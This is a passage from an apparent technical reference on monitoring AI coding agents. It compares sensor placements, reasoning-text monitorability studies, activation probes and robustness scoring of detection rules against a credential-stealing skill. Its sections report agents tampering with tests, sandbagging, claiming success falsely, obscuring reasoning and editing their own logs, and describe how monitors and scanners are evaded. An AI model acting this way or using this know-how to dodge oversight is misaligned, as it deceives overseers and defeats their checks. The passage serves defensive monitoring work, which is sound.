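| Basic gateway, direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, direct network access blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's program | 5 | 0 | 1 |
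| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

Adding a gateway to harness permissions doesn't increase the number of kinds of action that can be checked. The gateway provides a second record of some tool calls, including the request as sent, but all of those calls already pass through the harness. Only the kernel position can check five kinds of action. Harness permissions cover the one kind that the kernel position can't check, so the two together cover every kind.

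The count of 13 doesn't measure how informative the records are. A kernel control can inspect file paths, network addresses and process history, but not the name of the tool or the session. The analysis also doesn't weight kinds of action by how often they occur. Some may occur constantly and others almost never, so 13 of 15 doesn't mean that the kernel position covers 87% of what an agent does.

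Toyoda and colleagues then tested real controls on a fixed set of 15 actions (the match with the number of kinds is a coincidence). They replayed the same actions each time without a language model, while a separate kernel sensor recorded what actually happened. Before each run, they issued an action that the control had to refuse and checked that the refusal appeared in its log. Any team can run the same check. An empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry observed in a November 2026 blog post.

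ActPlane, the kernel control in the test, evaluated 7 of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. It didn't evaluate any of the seven tool calls, and it missed one network action because of a documented gap in its hooks. Its total is well below the derived figure of 13 kinds out of 15, which is how many a kernel control could check if it had every necessary hook.

Harness permissions with a gateway had the opposite result, evaluating all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. Together, the two arrangements would cover 14 of the 15 actions, although nobody ran them at the same time.

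These numbers have important limits. The 15 test actions represent only 4 of the 15 kinds, so the results for the other 11, including every entry that depends on the setup, rest on analysis alone. The researchers also developed the list of kinds with the help of two AI models, and it may be incomplete. Most importantly, "checked" means only that a control had the opportunity to evaluate an action, so a control with a badly written policy could check all 15 actions and still allow a theft.

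### Choosing where to record

The harness log is the best record for deciding whether an action fits the user's request, because it contains the request. Monitoring at the kernel is the best way to find out whether any program opened a certain file. For the release-notes skill, the team cares about both questions but puts file access first, because a script could take the keys without leaving a trace in the harness log.

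Sensors also differ in how easily an agent could alter their records. The harness usually writes its log with the user's rights, so an agent with the same rights may be able to change it. An agent without administrator rights would find a kernel sensor much harder to interfere with. A gateway or network sensor on another machine is harder still to tamper with, and the team can protect the other records by copying them to a separate machine as they are written. Zheng and colleagues describe the kernel and network boundaries as tamper-proof, but this can't hold against an agent with administrator rights, because AgentSight's monitoring software runs on the same machine as the agent.

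Kernel records are the noisiest because they cover every program on the machine unless the sensor filters them. Filtering by process ancestry helps, but even one harmless agent can generate a lot of activity. Each of the three citation-checking runs made between 125 and 165 connections to Crossref alone. A team will have far less to store and review if it records only access to sensitive files and connections to unapproved hosts, but it will miss anything it didn't think to include.

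Installation and maintenance are probably a bigger drawback of a kernel sensor than lost speed. The team has to install it on every machine that runs an agent, and it has to work with that machine's kernel. Toyoda and colleagues got ActPlane to load on only one of the three kernel versions they tried. A gateway can serve many agents from one place, which may explain why gateways form the largest group among the deployed systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified.

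Less informative records carry less privacy risk. A kernel event typically contains a path or an address, and a flow record contains even less. Full prompts, tool results and decrypted traffic can contain personal data and credentials. If an agent reads a file of secret keys and the harness records the result, the log will also contain those keys.

For this skill, the team could reasonably start by blocking network access except to approved hosts and recording every process that opens the credentials file. It could add the harness log, with file paths and commands but not file contents. The team could then check whether a process in the session opened the file and later tried to contact an unapproved address, and find the tool call that started that process. It still couldn't tell what the skill sent to an approved host.

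## Reading the model's reasoning, activations and weights

Suppose the kernel sensor records that the agent's own file-reading tool opened the credentials file during the release-notes session. The kernel event is the same whether the agent needed a key for the code-hosting service, obeyed a hostile instruction in the project's change history, or opened the file by mistake. The model's reasoning text can help distinguish these cases because the model writes it before the tool call and often mentions what the call is for. A team with access to the model itself can also measure its activations while it runs, or examine its weights beforehand.

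None of these signals reveals much about a bundled script whose code the model never read.

### What reasoning text adds to a record of actions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of the company's flagship model, concludes that a monitor could flag many highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning text. Its example of an ambiguous case is *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't solve the problem or chose not to.

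OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) compared a monitor that received only an agent's actions, such as code changes and commands, with one that also received the agent's reasoning text. Both monitors used GPT-4o, a separate language model. The agent was a reasoning model still in training. It had to make all the tests pass for partly finished code, and it sometimes did so by tampering with the tests.

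The monitor with reasoning text caught almost all the cheating that the action-only monitor caught, and a lot that it missed. This was easy because the agent often wrote out its plan, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". Two exploits accounted for the largest spikes in cheating, so the comparison probably depends heavily on how visible those two were. The result is good evidence that reasoning text can reveal intent, but weaker evidence about how often it will do so for other kinds of harm.

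### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a later OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, an agent that explains itself in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that doesn't understand French.

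The study's score combines two familiar rates:

*monitorability = recall × (1 − false positive rate)*

A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The skill detector that Truong-Le and colleagues built would score 0.85 × 0.92 = 0.78. Cisco's scanner with its language model had the same recall in their test, but its false alarms would reduce its score to 0.28. Unlike precision, the score doesn't change with the base rate, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, a team can't use it to work out how many of its alerts will be real.

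To calculate the score, the researchers need to know the truth about each run. They used three kinds of test:

- *Intervention tests* change something in the agent's input, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- *Process tests* use problems with few known routes to a correct answer. If the agent answers correctly, the monitor should find evidence of one of those routes.
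- *Outcome tests* use tasks whose results reveal what the agent did. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the agent must have cheated.

Intervention tests are the hardest to score, because the agent might have given the same answer without the hint. Suppose it chooses D on 25% of runs without a hint and on 85% of runs with a hint that D is correct. The hint raised the rate by 60 points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or 71%, of the D answers in the second group. Guan and colleagues score a monitor's recall as 100% if it flags at least that share of those answers, and as 50% if it flags half that share.

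This scoring is lenient on the monitor. In the paper's example, the agent follows the hint on 80% of runs and guesses on the rest, so the hint causes 94% of the D answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of the answers caused by the hint and still get a perfect score.

The study's main monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, did poorly when it saw only tool calls, their results and final answers. It did much better with only the reasoning text, and best overall with all of these together. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A team could therefore use a smaller model and let it reason for longer, which would make it easier to monitor at similar capability but use more compute.

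Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, with the least monitorable reasoning text of the models tested but actions that were relatively easy to monitor. In OpenAI's own training runs, Guan and colleagues also found a few cases where the text of a final answer fooled the monitor, so giving a monitor more to read doesn't always help. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have made OpenAI's reasoning text look more monitorable than it would to other monitors.

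### What reasoning text can leave out

A model's reasoning text records only part of its computation. Guan and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to record everything, because a monitor only needs enough information to identify the property in question. This standard is reasonable for the release-notes agent. If the text reveals a plan to upload the keys, the team doesn't need a full account of how the model chose a command.

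But some harmful behaviour takes no planning. In one group of tests, the agent had broken tools or lacked essential information, and it misbehaved by claiming success or hiding the failure. Guan and colleagues found that the monitor couldn't detect some of these cases. They suggest that the agent can tell such a simple lie without reasoning about it first. Reasoning text is more dependable when the harmful task is too hard to complete without reasoning.

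Training can also make reasoning text less informative. In its 2025 experiment, OpenAI gave the agent a lower reward whenever its reasoning text triggered the monitor. The agent then cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. A developer looking only at the monitor's alerts could easily have concluded that the problem was solved. OpenAI therefore recommends against strong training pressure on reasoning text.

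Guan and colleagues tested two kinds of training pressure on smaller models. Rewarding obscure reasoning in general sharply reduced monitorability, mostly by making the reasoning much shorter. Penalising three specific topics had a visible effect on only one of 13 evaluations, perhaps because those topics rarely came up in training. A narrow mistake in training might therefore do limited damage, but a test suite could also miss it.

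OpenAI accidentally let automated graders score the reasoning text of some of its recent models during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

OpenAI is "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT [chain-of-thought] grading pressures" for Astra. This does not guarantee that no grader ever had access to the text, and it does not rule out indirect pressure. Guan and colleagues warn that rewarding certain final answers can affect the reasoning before them, and that length limits can encourage a model to leave things out.

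### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra was substantially less monitorable through its reasoning text than earlier models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it compared Astra against, also acting as the monitor, the results depended on what the monitor could read:

| Monitor's access | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text only | Lower at most lengths of text; the gap narrows for long texts |
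| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

The gap arose mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and more often wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared texts of similar length, much but not all of the gap disappeared. In one test, a patient's opinion of their own diagnosis shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning text gave a medical argument that appeared independent of that opinion. Part of the gap might also come from using Sol as the monitor, if models interpret text in their own style more easily.

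The improvement in action-only monitoring is smaller than it looks. The gain was real in two tests, where Astra's final answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them. In another, OpenAI had told both models to leak confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid the figures less skilfully.

OpenAI also measured *controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning text. High controllability is bad for monitoring because a model that can shape its reasoning on request may be able to hide something in it. OpenAI had earlier judged that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. But in reasoning texts of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

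Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models on mathematics problems with no reasoning text. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol had the same success rate on problems that would take 3.6 minutes. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. But if the difference is even roughly right, a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning text could miss tasks that Sol would have had to work through in writing.

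A monitor with access to the full record can still miss behaviour it isn't designed to detect. OpenAI told Sol and Astra to answer some multiple-choice questions wrongly on purpose. The first layer of OpenAI's general production monitor, which had access to the whole record, flagged almost none of these answers. A specialised monitor with only the reasoning text caught nearly all of Sol's, even when Sol was told to hide what it was doing. It caught fewer than 11% of Astra's when Astra was given the same instructions.

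OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its other tests suggested that the model was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes from tests in which it was instructed to try. But OpenAI expects that it would soon lose much of its confidence in detecting misbehaviour if future models showed the same decline. Tomek Korbak, a member of its technical staff, wrote that reasoning-text monitoring has "no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

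### How an activation probe works

An activation probe uses the numbers inside the model instead of the words it writes. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers, its internal state. A simple probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold:

*score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b*

*flag the case if σ(score) > τ*

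Here *x* is the internal state, a list of *d* numbers, *w* is the probe's weights, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. Suppose a state had only three numbers, (0.5, −1, 2), and the weights were (2, 1, 0.5) with *b* = −0.5. The score would be 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which σ turns into about 0.62. The probe would flag this case at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

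*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers passed labelled harmful and harmless prompts through Gemini 2.5 Flash and saved the internal states from a middle layer. They adjusted the probe's weights to reduce its errors on these examples, without changing the language model. For each probe design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation prompts.

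A prompt has many tokens, so the probe also has to combine their scores into one. Averaging them is simplest, but works badly when a short harmful request sits in a long prompt. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 5 each and 990 harmless ones score −1 each. The average is −0.94, so the probe would probably pass the prompt. If the probe instead averages each run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result, the score is 5. But a long harmless prompt contains many runs of ten tokens, and any of them could cause a false alarm.

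### How probes do on unfamiliar prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on much longer ones, many of which contained whole code repositories. They also tested the probes on conversations that became harmful over several turns and on harmless conversations about security. The windowed probe below uses runs of ten tokens, with learned weights that let some tokens count more than others.

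| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attack prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Multi-turn attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| Simple probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 98.3% | 75.4% | 94.6% |
| Attention probe, no windows | 0.0% | 12.1% | 3.3% | 64.1% |
| Windowed attention probe | 1.2% | 97.0% | 11.5% | 73.8% |
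| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.7% | 93.9% | 19.7% | 86.5% |

The simple averaging probe caught about 86% of attacks in short prompts but missed almost all of them in long prompts. The windowed probe fixed this without training on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues also fixed it by training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts, but that took 22 times as much compute.

Multi-turn attacks remained difficult even though the training data included some. The rates for harmless conversations are imprecise. They are consistent with a test set of 61 conversations, in which one conversation changes the rate by 1.6 points.

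The best probes were roughly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as monitors. Kramár and colleagues write in one place that a version of the windowed probe outperformed all the language models, but in their main results they report a weighted error of 2.50% for it, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. This measure counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a team that weights these errors differently could rank the classifiers differently.

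These tests cover users' requests, not agents' behaviour. A probe for cyberattack requests would probably not flag "write the release notes", even if the agent later uploaded the keys. To detect the upload, the team would need a probe trained on examples of agents taking secrets and of agents using keys legitimately. The Gemini results suggest that the team should test such a probe on long sessions in particular, since a few harmful steps could occur among hours of ordinary work.

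### What probes cost

A probe adds little to the cost of running a model because it reads internal states that the model computes anyway. A monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double that cost. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model monitors they tested. They also got a lower error rate than with the language model Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost, by consulting Flash only when the probe was uncertain, although the error bars were wide.

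A complete monitoring system adds computing costs even when it uses probes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that runs activation classifiers on every token the model generates. The classifiers pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators, which examine tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole session. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. That figure includes the investigators, not just the probes.

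### Inspecting weights and architecture

Unlike these runtime signals, weights are static. The simplest check is to compare a hash of the weight files with one recorded earlier, as a team can do for a skill.

If the files differ, the team can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly which weights changed and by how much. This could expose an undisclosed update, but it's much less informative about behaviour. Ordinary further training can change a large share of the weights slightly, and no single weight means "upload the keys" in the way that a line in a skill's script may name the credentials file.

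Weight inspection can also look for a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A scan might search the weights for statistical patterns that training a backdoor tends to leave. The scan could find a backdoor whose trigger never appears in testing, but only if the backdoor leaves a pattern that the scan covers. Other methods search for the trigger by trying inputs and measuring the model's response, so they produce runtime signals.

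Comparing how two versions behave also requires running both. OpenAI measured the fall in Astra's monitorability by giving Astra and Sol the same tests.

A model's architecture can provide a more direct warning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. This lets it do more computation before producing the next word, but part of its reasoning is then not in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised the original report of this design for causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped architecture.

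In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain the rise in controllability. That doesn't establish how much reasoning the loops move out of the text. If they move a lot, activation probes would become more important, because the internal states would still be measurable.

### Who has access to the model's internals

Access to a model's reasoning, activations and weights depends on who runs the model. In the table below, "host" means an organisation that runs a model with published weights on its own servers.

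| Signal | Developer | Host | Customer of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Full | Full, if the model writes any | Full, summarised or missing |
| Activations | Yes | Yes | Normally no |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| What training rewarded | Yes | Only if the developer discloses it | Only if the developer discloses it |

Access to reasoning text varies most between providers. Among the models Guan and colleagues chose from other companies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking provided full text, while the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3 series provided only summaries. A summary may leave out the line a monitor needs, or may be missing altogether. OpenAI reports that up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks in the AI Security Institute's tests of Astra.

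Outside evaluators can get more access than ordinary customers, but not always as much as they need. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had access to Astra for three days and could read its full reasoning text on two of those days. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning text, so it had to use an older model for part of its comparison.

OpenAI has released datasets and code for some of the monitorability tests, so outsiders can repeat those tests on models whose reasoning is available. OpenAI is confident that graders put no significant pressure on Astra's reasoning, but outsiders have no similar way to check this.

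The release-notes team probably uses a model hosted by a provider. It can save whatever reasoning text it receives and use it to investigate an agent that opened the credentials file. It should record when that text is missing and not treat the gap as a sign that nothing was wrong. To use its own activation probe, the team would have to run a model with published weights, collect labelled examples of agents handling secrets, and retest the probe whenever it changed the model.

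## Judging how well each signal resists obfuscation and evasion

A signal that exposes a harmful skill today may miss the next version if the skill's author can easily change what the signal detects. Renaming a script takes seconds, but a script that copies keys out of the credentials file has to open that file. *Robustness* is the effort an adversary needs to avoid producing an observable. It is separate from accuracy, and some of the most accurate signals are very easy to evade.

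### The Pyramid of Pain

David Bianco published a well-known ranking of signals by robustness, *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), soon after the security company Mandiant released a detailed report on a hacking group. He complained that defenders were searching their traffic for the group's domain names and paying little attention to the report's data on how its tools behaved. In his view, an indicator is worth more if losing it causes the adversary more trouble. From least to most trouble, his levels are:

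- *File hashes.* The adversary only has to change a single byte of the file.
- *Internet addresses.* An adversary can switch to another one with very little effort.
- *Domain names.* The adversary has to register and host a new one, which may take a day or two to become visible across the internet.
- *Traces on a network or machine.* If a tool identifies itself to websites in an unusual way, for example, the adversary has to work out what gave it away and fix it.
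- *Tools.* The adversary has to find or write a replacement and learn to use it.
- *Tactics, techniques and procedures*, meaning the adversary's way of working. The adversary has to learn new behaviour or give up.

A signal in a low position can still be reliable. Bianco called hashes the most accurate type of indicator, because two different files almost never share one.

### Five levels, and a column for the sensor

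In 2023 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense developed the pyramid into Summiting the Pyramid, a method for scoring detection rules. The method is organised around *techniques*, the entries in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of what intruders do. It merges Bianco's lower levels, splits his upper ones, and arrives at five:

| Level | What the rule looks for | What avoiding it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passing values, such as hashes, file names, addresses and process numbers | A trivial change |
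| 2 | Features of a tool that the adversary brought along | Altering or replacing the tool |
| 3 | Features of a tool that was already on the system | Doing without that tool or function |
| 4 | Behaviour that some ways of carrying out the technique require | Switching to a substantially different way |
| 5 | Behaviour that every way of carrying out the technique requires | Giving up the technique |

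Scheduled tasks in Windows illustrate level 5. An intruder can create one with any of several programs, but Windows keeps its list of tasks in one part of the registry, the database where it stores settings. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Observables Quick Search* therefore places changes to that part of the registry at level 5.

At Level 3, an adversary can't easily modify the tool because the organisation manages it, but employees use the same tool. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Level 3* warns that this makes malicious use much harder to distinguish from normal use, a drawback that the level's rank doesn't reflect.

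The columns show where the record comes from. Column A covers applications and their libraries, column U covers the part of the operating system outside the kernel, and column K covers the kernel. An adversary can sometimes bypass a higher layer and use a lower one directly, so records from lower layers are usually harder to avoid. A rule's score combines its level and column, so 4K means level 4 with a kernel sensor.

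*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) added two columns for network traffic in the method's second version. Column P covers signals in the payload, and column H covers those in the packet headers. Headers score higher because they remain readable when the payload is encrypted.

### How the scores combine

Most rules have several conditions. If R(A) is the level of condition A, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables* gives these rules:

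*R(A AND B) = the lower of R(A) and R(B)*

*R(A OR B) = the higher of R(A) and R(B)*

*R(NOT A) = R(A)*

The first two follow from what the adversary has to do. To evade a rule that requires both conditions, the adversary only needs to avoid the easier one, but if either condition triggers the rule, the adversary has to avoid the harder one too. The OR rule has one exception. Two level 4 behaviours that together cover every way of carrying out a technique make a level 5 rule, because switching from one way to another no longer helps.

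The Center also covers conditions that are certain to be met. If A is always met, "A AND B" has the same robustness level as B. For example, a release-notes skill might have to open the credentials file in every session to log in to the code-hosting service. A rule that requires both the file access and an unapproved connection is then only as robust as the connection condition.

The NOT rule doesn't fit every case. An alert for files that match the hash of a known malicious file is at level 1, since an adversary can avoid it by making any small change to the file. But the same kind of change sets off an alert for files that *don't* match the approved version. Similarly, an adversary can easily avoid a list of known bad addresses by switching to a new address, but that doesn't help against an alert for every address missing from the approved list.

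Exclusions, which stop a rule from firing on known harmless activity, can do a lot of damage to a score. Suppose a rule reports every process that opens the credentials file, at level 4, except processes with a certain name. A process name is at level 1, so the whole rule drops to level 1. If the exclusion also requires a valid digital signature, which the Center lists at level 3, the calculation becomes:

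*lower of 4 and (higher of 1 and 3) = 3*

Joining two conditions with "AND" inside the exclusion raises the score, because an adversary must meet both to hide there. Adams and colleagues therefore advise building exclusions from values that are hard for an adversary to imitate.

### Raising a rule from level 1 to level 2

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense demonstrates the method on a published rule for detecting AdFind, a program that intruders use to list the accounts and computers in a company's directory. The rule has two conditions, and both must hold:

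- the command contains one of five terms that AdFind uses, such as "trustdmp";
- the program's file name, in a field called Image, ends in "adfind.exe".

The command terms are at level 2 because changing them means changing AdFind's source code. The file name is at level 1 because anyone can rename a file. The rule gets the lower of the two levels, which is 1. The Center assumes the records come from Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that logs activity on Windows, and places Sysmon's process record in column U, so the full score is 1U.

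The improved rule replaces the field Image with OriginalFileName, a name stored inside the program file that stays the same when someone renames the file. Changing this name means altering the program itself, so the condition moves to level 2. Both conditions are now at level 2, and the rule scores 2U.

The Center's lookup table lists OriginalFileName at level 3, not 2. The difference probably depends on whether the intruder supplied the tool. Intruders bring AdFind with them and can alter it, while the field is more stable in a program that was already installed. The discrepancy doesn't change the result here, since the command terms would keep the rule at level 2 anyway.

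Moving to a kernel record would not have been enough, because an adversary could still avoid the rule by renaming the program. Windows' own record of new processes is in column K, but its counterpart to the Image field is also an ordinary file name at level 1, so a rule using that field would score 1K.

### Scoring five signals from the release-notes skill

The Center built its levels for Windows and network data. The scores below are this reference's own judgements about how those levels apply to an agent, and no experiment has tested them. The technique to detect is sending keys from the credentials file to an unapproved address.

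| Signal | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bundled script contains the name of the credentials file | 1, no column | The text can change while the behaviour stays the same |
| A decoy key appears in readable form in outgoing traffic | 1P | The key can leave in another form, and the sensor has to be able to read the payload |
| The harness log shows its file-reading tool opening the credentials file | 3A | The skill's author can't alter the tool, but a script can read the file without it |
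| A kernel event shows any process opening the credentials file | 4K | Taking keys from the file requires opening it, but copies of the keys may exist elsewhere |
| A flow record shows a connection to an address off the approved list | 4H | Sending data straight to an unapproved address requires a connection, but data could also travel through an approved service |

The table has no column for the static signal because that signal doesn't depend on a sensor that watches the skill run. The table also leaves out reasoning text because the levels measure an adversary's effort, and reasoning text can lose information without any adversary, for example through training pressure.

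The team can raise some of these scores by changing the environment. If it removes every other copy of the keys, including those in the memory of running programs, nobody can take them without opening the file, and the kernel event moves to level 5. Closing the route through approved services would do the same for the connection record.

The combination rules also help in designing alerts. An alert that requires both the file access and the unapproved connection is at level 4. Also requiring the script to name the file would probably make the alert more precise, but would lower it to level 1. Adding the decoy key as an alternative, with OR, keeps the alert at level 4 and also catches a key sent in readable form through an approved host.

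These scores measure how well a signal resists evasion, not how useful it is. The decoy key is at level 1, but when it appears, it is by far the most convincing signal in the table. Legitimate logins also produce the kernel event, which is at level 4. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a new version of the method that scores precision alongside robustness for this reason.

### What the scores leave out

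Feffer adds *implementation coverage*, the share of the known ways to carry out a technique that a team's rules can detect. If the rules detect two of eight known ways, coverage is 2/8. In the release-notes skill, either the harness's own tool or a bundled script could obtain the keys. A rule that uses the harness log detects one of these methods, and a rule that uses the kernel event detects both.

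Coverage is measured only against the listed ways of carrying out a technique. The Center compiled its catalogue from recorded intrusions and a public collection of attack tests, and used a language model for much of the sorting. Level 5 has the same weakness because it depends on a claim about every way of carrying out a technique, including ways that nobody has found yet. That claim is harder to support for agents, whose tools change with each update, than for the Windows registry.

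The original version covered only Windows. The 2024 version added network traffic, but neither has a column for a harness log or a model's activations. Placing signals takes judgement even on Windows. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists one Sysmon event, the creation of a pipe between programs, under user mode in its lookup table but under the kernel in *Column K*.

A more serious omission for agents is tampering. The method assumes the team can trust its records, so column K means an adversary will find it hard to avoid *producing* a record, but may still be able to alter or delete it. The harness log's score of 3A is therefore too high if the agent can edit the log.

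Finally, robustness is only one reason to collect a record. Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, score log sources on six measures:

- how detailed and exact the data is;
- how much volume it generates;
- how soon it arrives;
- how hard it is to evade;
- how many ways of carrying out a technique it covers;
- how much it reveals about intent.

The score excludes cost because cost varies so much between teams. A kernel record that arrives an hour late may be very robust but still useless for stopping an upload.

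### What happened when skills were rewritten to look harmless

Ji and colleagues tested two detectors on 622 malicious skills found in the wild, before and after rewriting the skills to look harmless. Detection by Cisco's static scanner fell from 98.6% to 10.1%, while detection by their own sandbox auditor, SkillDetonate, fell from 87.6% to 83.8%.

This is roughly what we would expect from the levels. The scanner depends on a skill's visible form, which the skill's author controls completely, while SkillDetonate depends on effects the skill must produce to do harm.

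But the gap is partly due to the test, because Ji and colleagues had tuned the rewriting against Cisco's scanner, not against SkillDetonate. They also tested both tools on a benchmark of constructed skills, using a disguise from other research. There, the scanner's detection rate rose from 64.0% to 84.7%, while SkillDetonate's fell from 98.0% to 89.3%. Evidently, a disguise can make a skill look more suspicious to a scanner it wasn't designed to fool.

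The 10.1% is therefore an estimate of how much a scanner catches once an adversary has studied it. It is reasonable to plan for this case because anyone can read the scanner's rules. An adversary who studied SkillDetonate as closely might also evade it more often than these figures suggest.

Static reading doesn't always fail this badly. When Ji and colleagues asked an agent whether each skill was malicious, its score fell from 84.1% to 79.4% on the same rewritten skills, although it dropped to 56.6% under a different disguise. They recommend keeping static scanners as a lightweight first filter but not relying on them to decide whether to trust a skill. For the release-notes team, an alert would still be worth investigating, but the absence of alerts would be weak evidence that a skill is safe if its author had reason to hide something.

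### Behaviour that stays dormant during a test

Some malware checks whether it is in a test environment and behaves well if it is. Ji and colleagues expect this evasion to be harder to counter in skills, because a skill can also influence the agent's judgement about where it is running.

Repeated runs help when the harmful step happens only some of the time. If it occurs in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

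*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each run has a 30% chance of revealing the behaviour (*p* = 0.3), five runs have an 83% chance of revealing it at least once. But if the skill never acts in that sandbox, *p* is zero and no number of runs will reveal the behaviour. The team then has to change the conditions. It can vary the wording of the task, the date, the project and the accounts that appear to exist, and make the sandbox more like a developer's machine.

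None of this guarantees that the harmful step will occur, and Ji and colleagues say they aim only to mitigate the problem. The team should therefore keep its sensors on after installation, because a skill that waits for real credentials has to act on the machine that holds them, where the same rule about file access applies.

A skill can also change after it is tested. Ji and colleagues suggest rechecking its file hashes before every run, though this also blocks skills that legitimately update themselves.

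### Encrypted traffic

Encryption weakens any signal that depends on reading the payload, even without an adversary. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Column P* points out that operating systems, services and applications routinely encrypt traffic. A search for the decoy key would miss the key in an ordinary encrypted upload.

The team can rely on the headers instead, but a header signal is robust only if it is also high-level, such as a connection that isn't on the approved list. Taint tracking and copying text before it is encrypted also avoid the problem, because neither depends on reading the payload in transit.

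### Records that the monitored process can alter

If an agent can write to its own log, a log with no suspicious entries is weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong. The team can record activity outside the agent's process, keep copies on another machine, and compare two independent records of the same activity to find gaps in either one. For example, if the kernel sensor shows that a session opened the credentials file but the harness log contains no session at that time, someone should find out why.

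A ransomware case in TrustedSec's *Building a Detection Foundation* shows the value of a second record. The intruders had disabled two different endpoint security products across the victim's sites, so investigators couldn't use them to reconstruct the attack. They made progress because one site also kept detailed audit logs on its domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts in a Windows network. This is a single case from a security consultancy, and it doesn't show how often a second record helps, but it involved the kind of tampering that Summiting the Pyramid leaves out.

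### Does harm have to show somewhere?

Ji and colleagues base SkillDetonate on the claim that an adversary can change how an attack is written, packaged or timed, but can't achieve anything without producing observable effects. This seems right for theft, destruction and the installation of malware. For example, keys can't reach an outside server unless some process sends them through the kernel. A team may still miss the effect because its sensors don't cover that route or because the harmful step didn't happen during the test, but a better-placed sensor could in principle record it.

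The claim is weaker when the harm is an omission. For example, hostile text in the project's files might lead the agent to leave a security warning out of the release notes. The agent would read the same files and write to the same place as in an uncompromised session. The harm would be visible in the finished notes, but only to someone who knows what they should contain.

It is also weaker when the effect looks like authorised work. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) calls a technique ambiguous when its observable characteristics don't settle whether the intent was malicious. Intruders often use tools already on a system, and the records they leave can match an administrator's. A more robust sensor doesn't help, because the record is already accurate and only the intent is unknown.

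They recommend adding three kinds of context. The first is outside information, such as a report that criminals are targeting the team's industry. The second is linked events, such as a connection soon after a file access. The third is detail about the event itself: who acted and with what privileges, what command or file was involved, when it happened, and where the data was or went.

Some of this context is less useful for monitoring agents. An agent normally acts under its user's account, so the account may not show whether the agent or the developer acted. Activity at three in the morning is suspicious for an office worker but ordinary for an agent running a long task. Many of these details are also easy to change. The Center's lookup table puts user names, login numbers and process numbers at level 1, so they are better used to help a reviewer interpret an alert than to suppress it.

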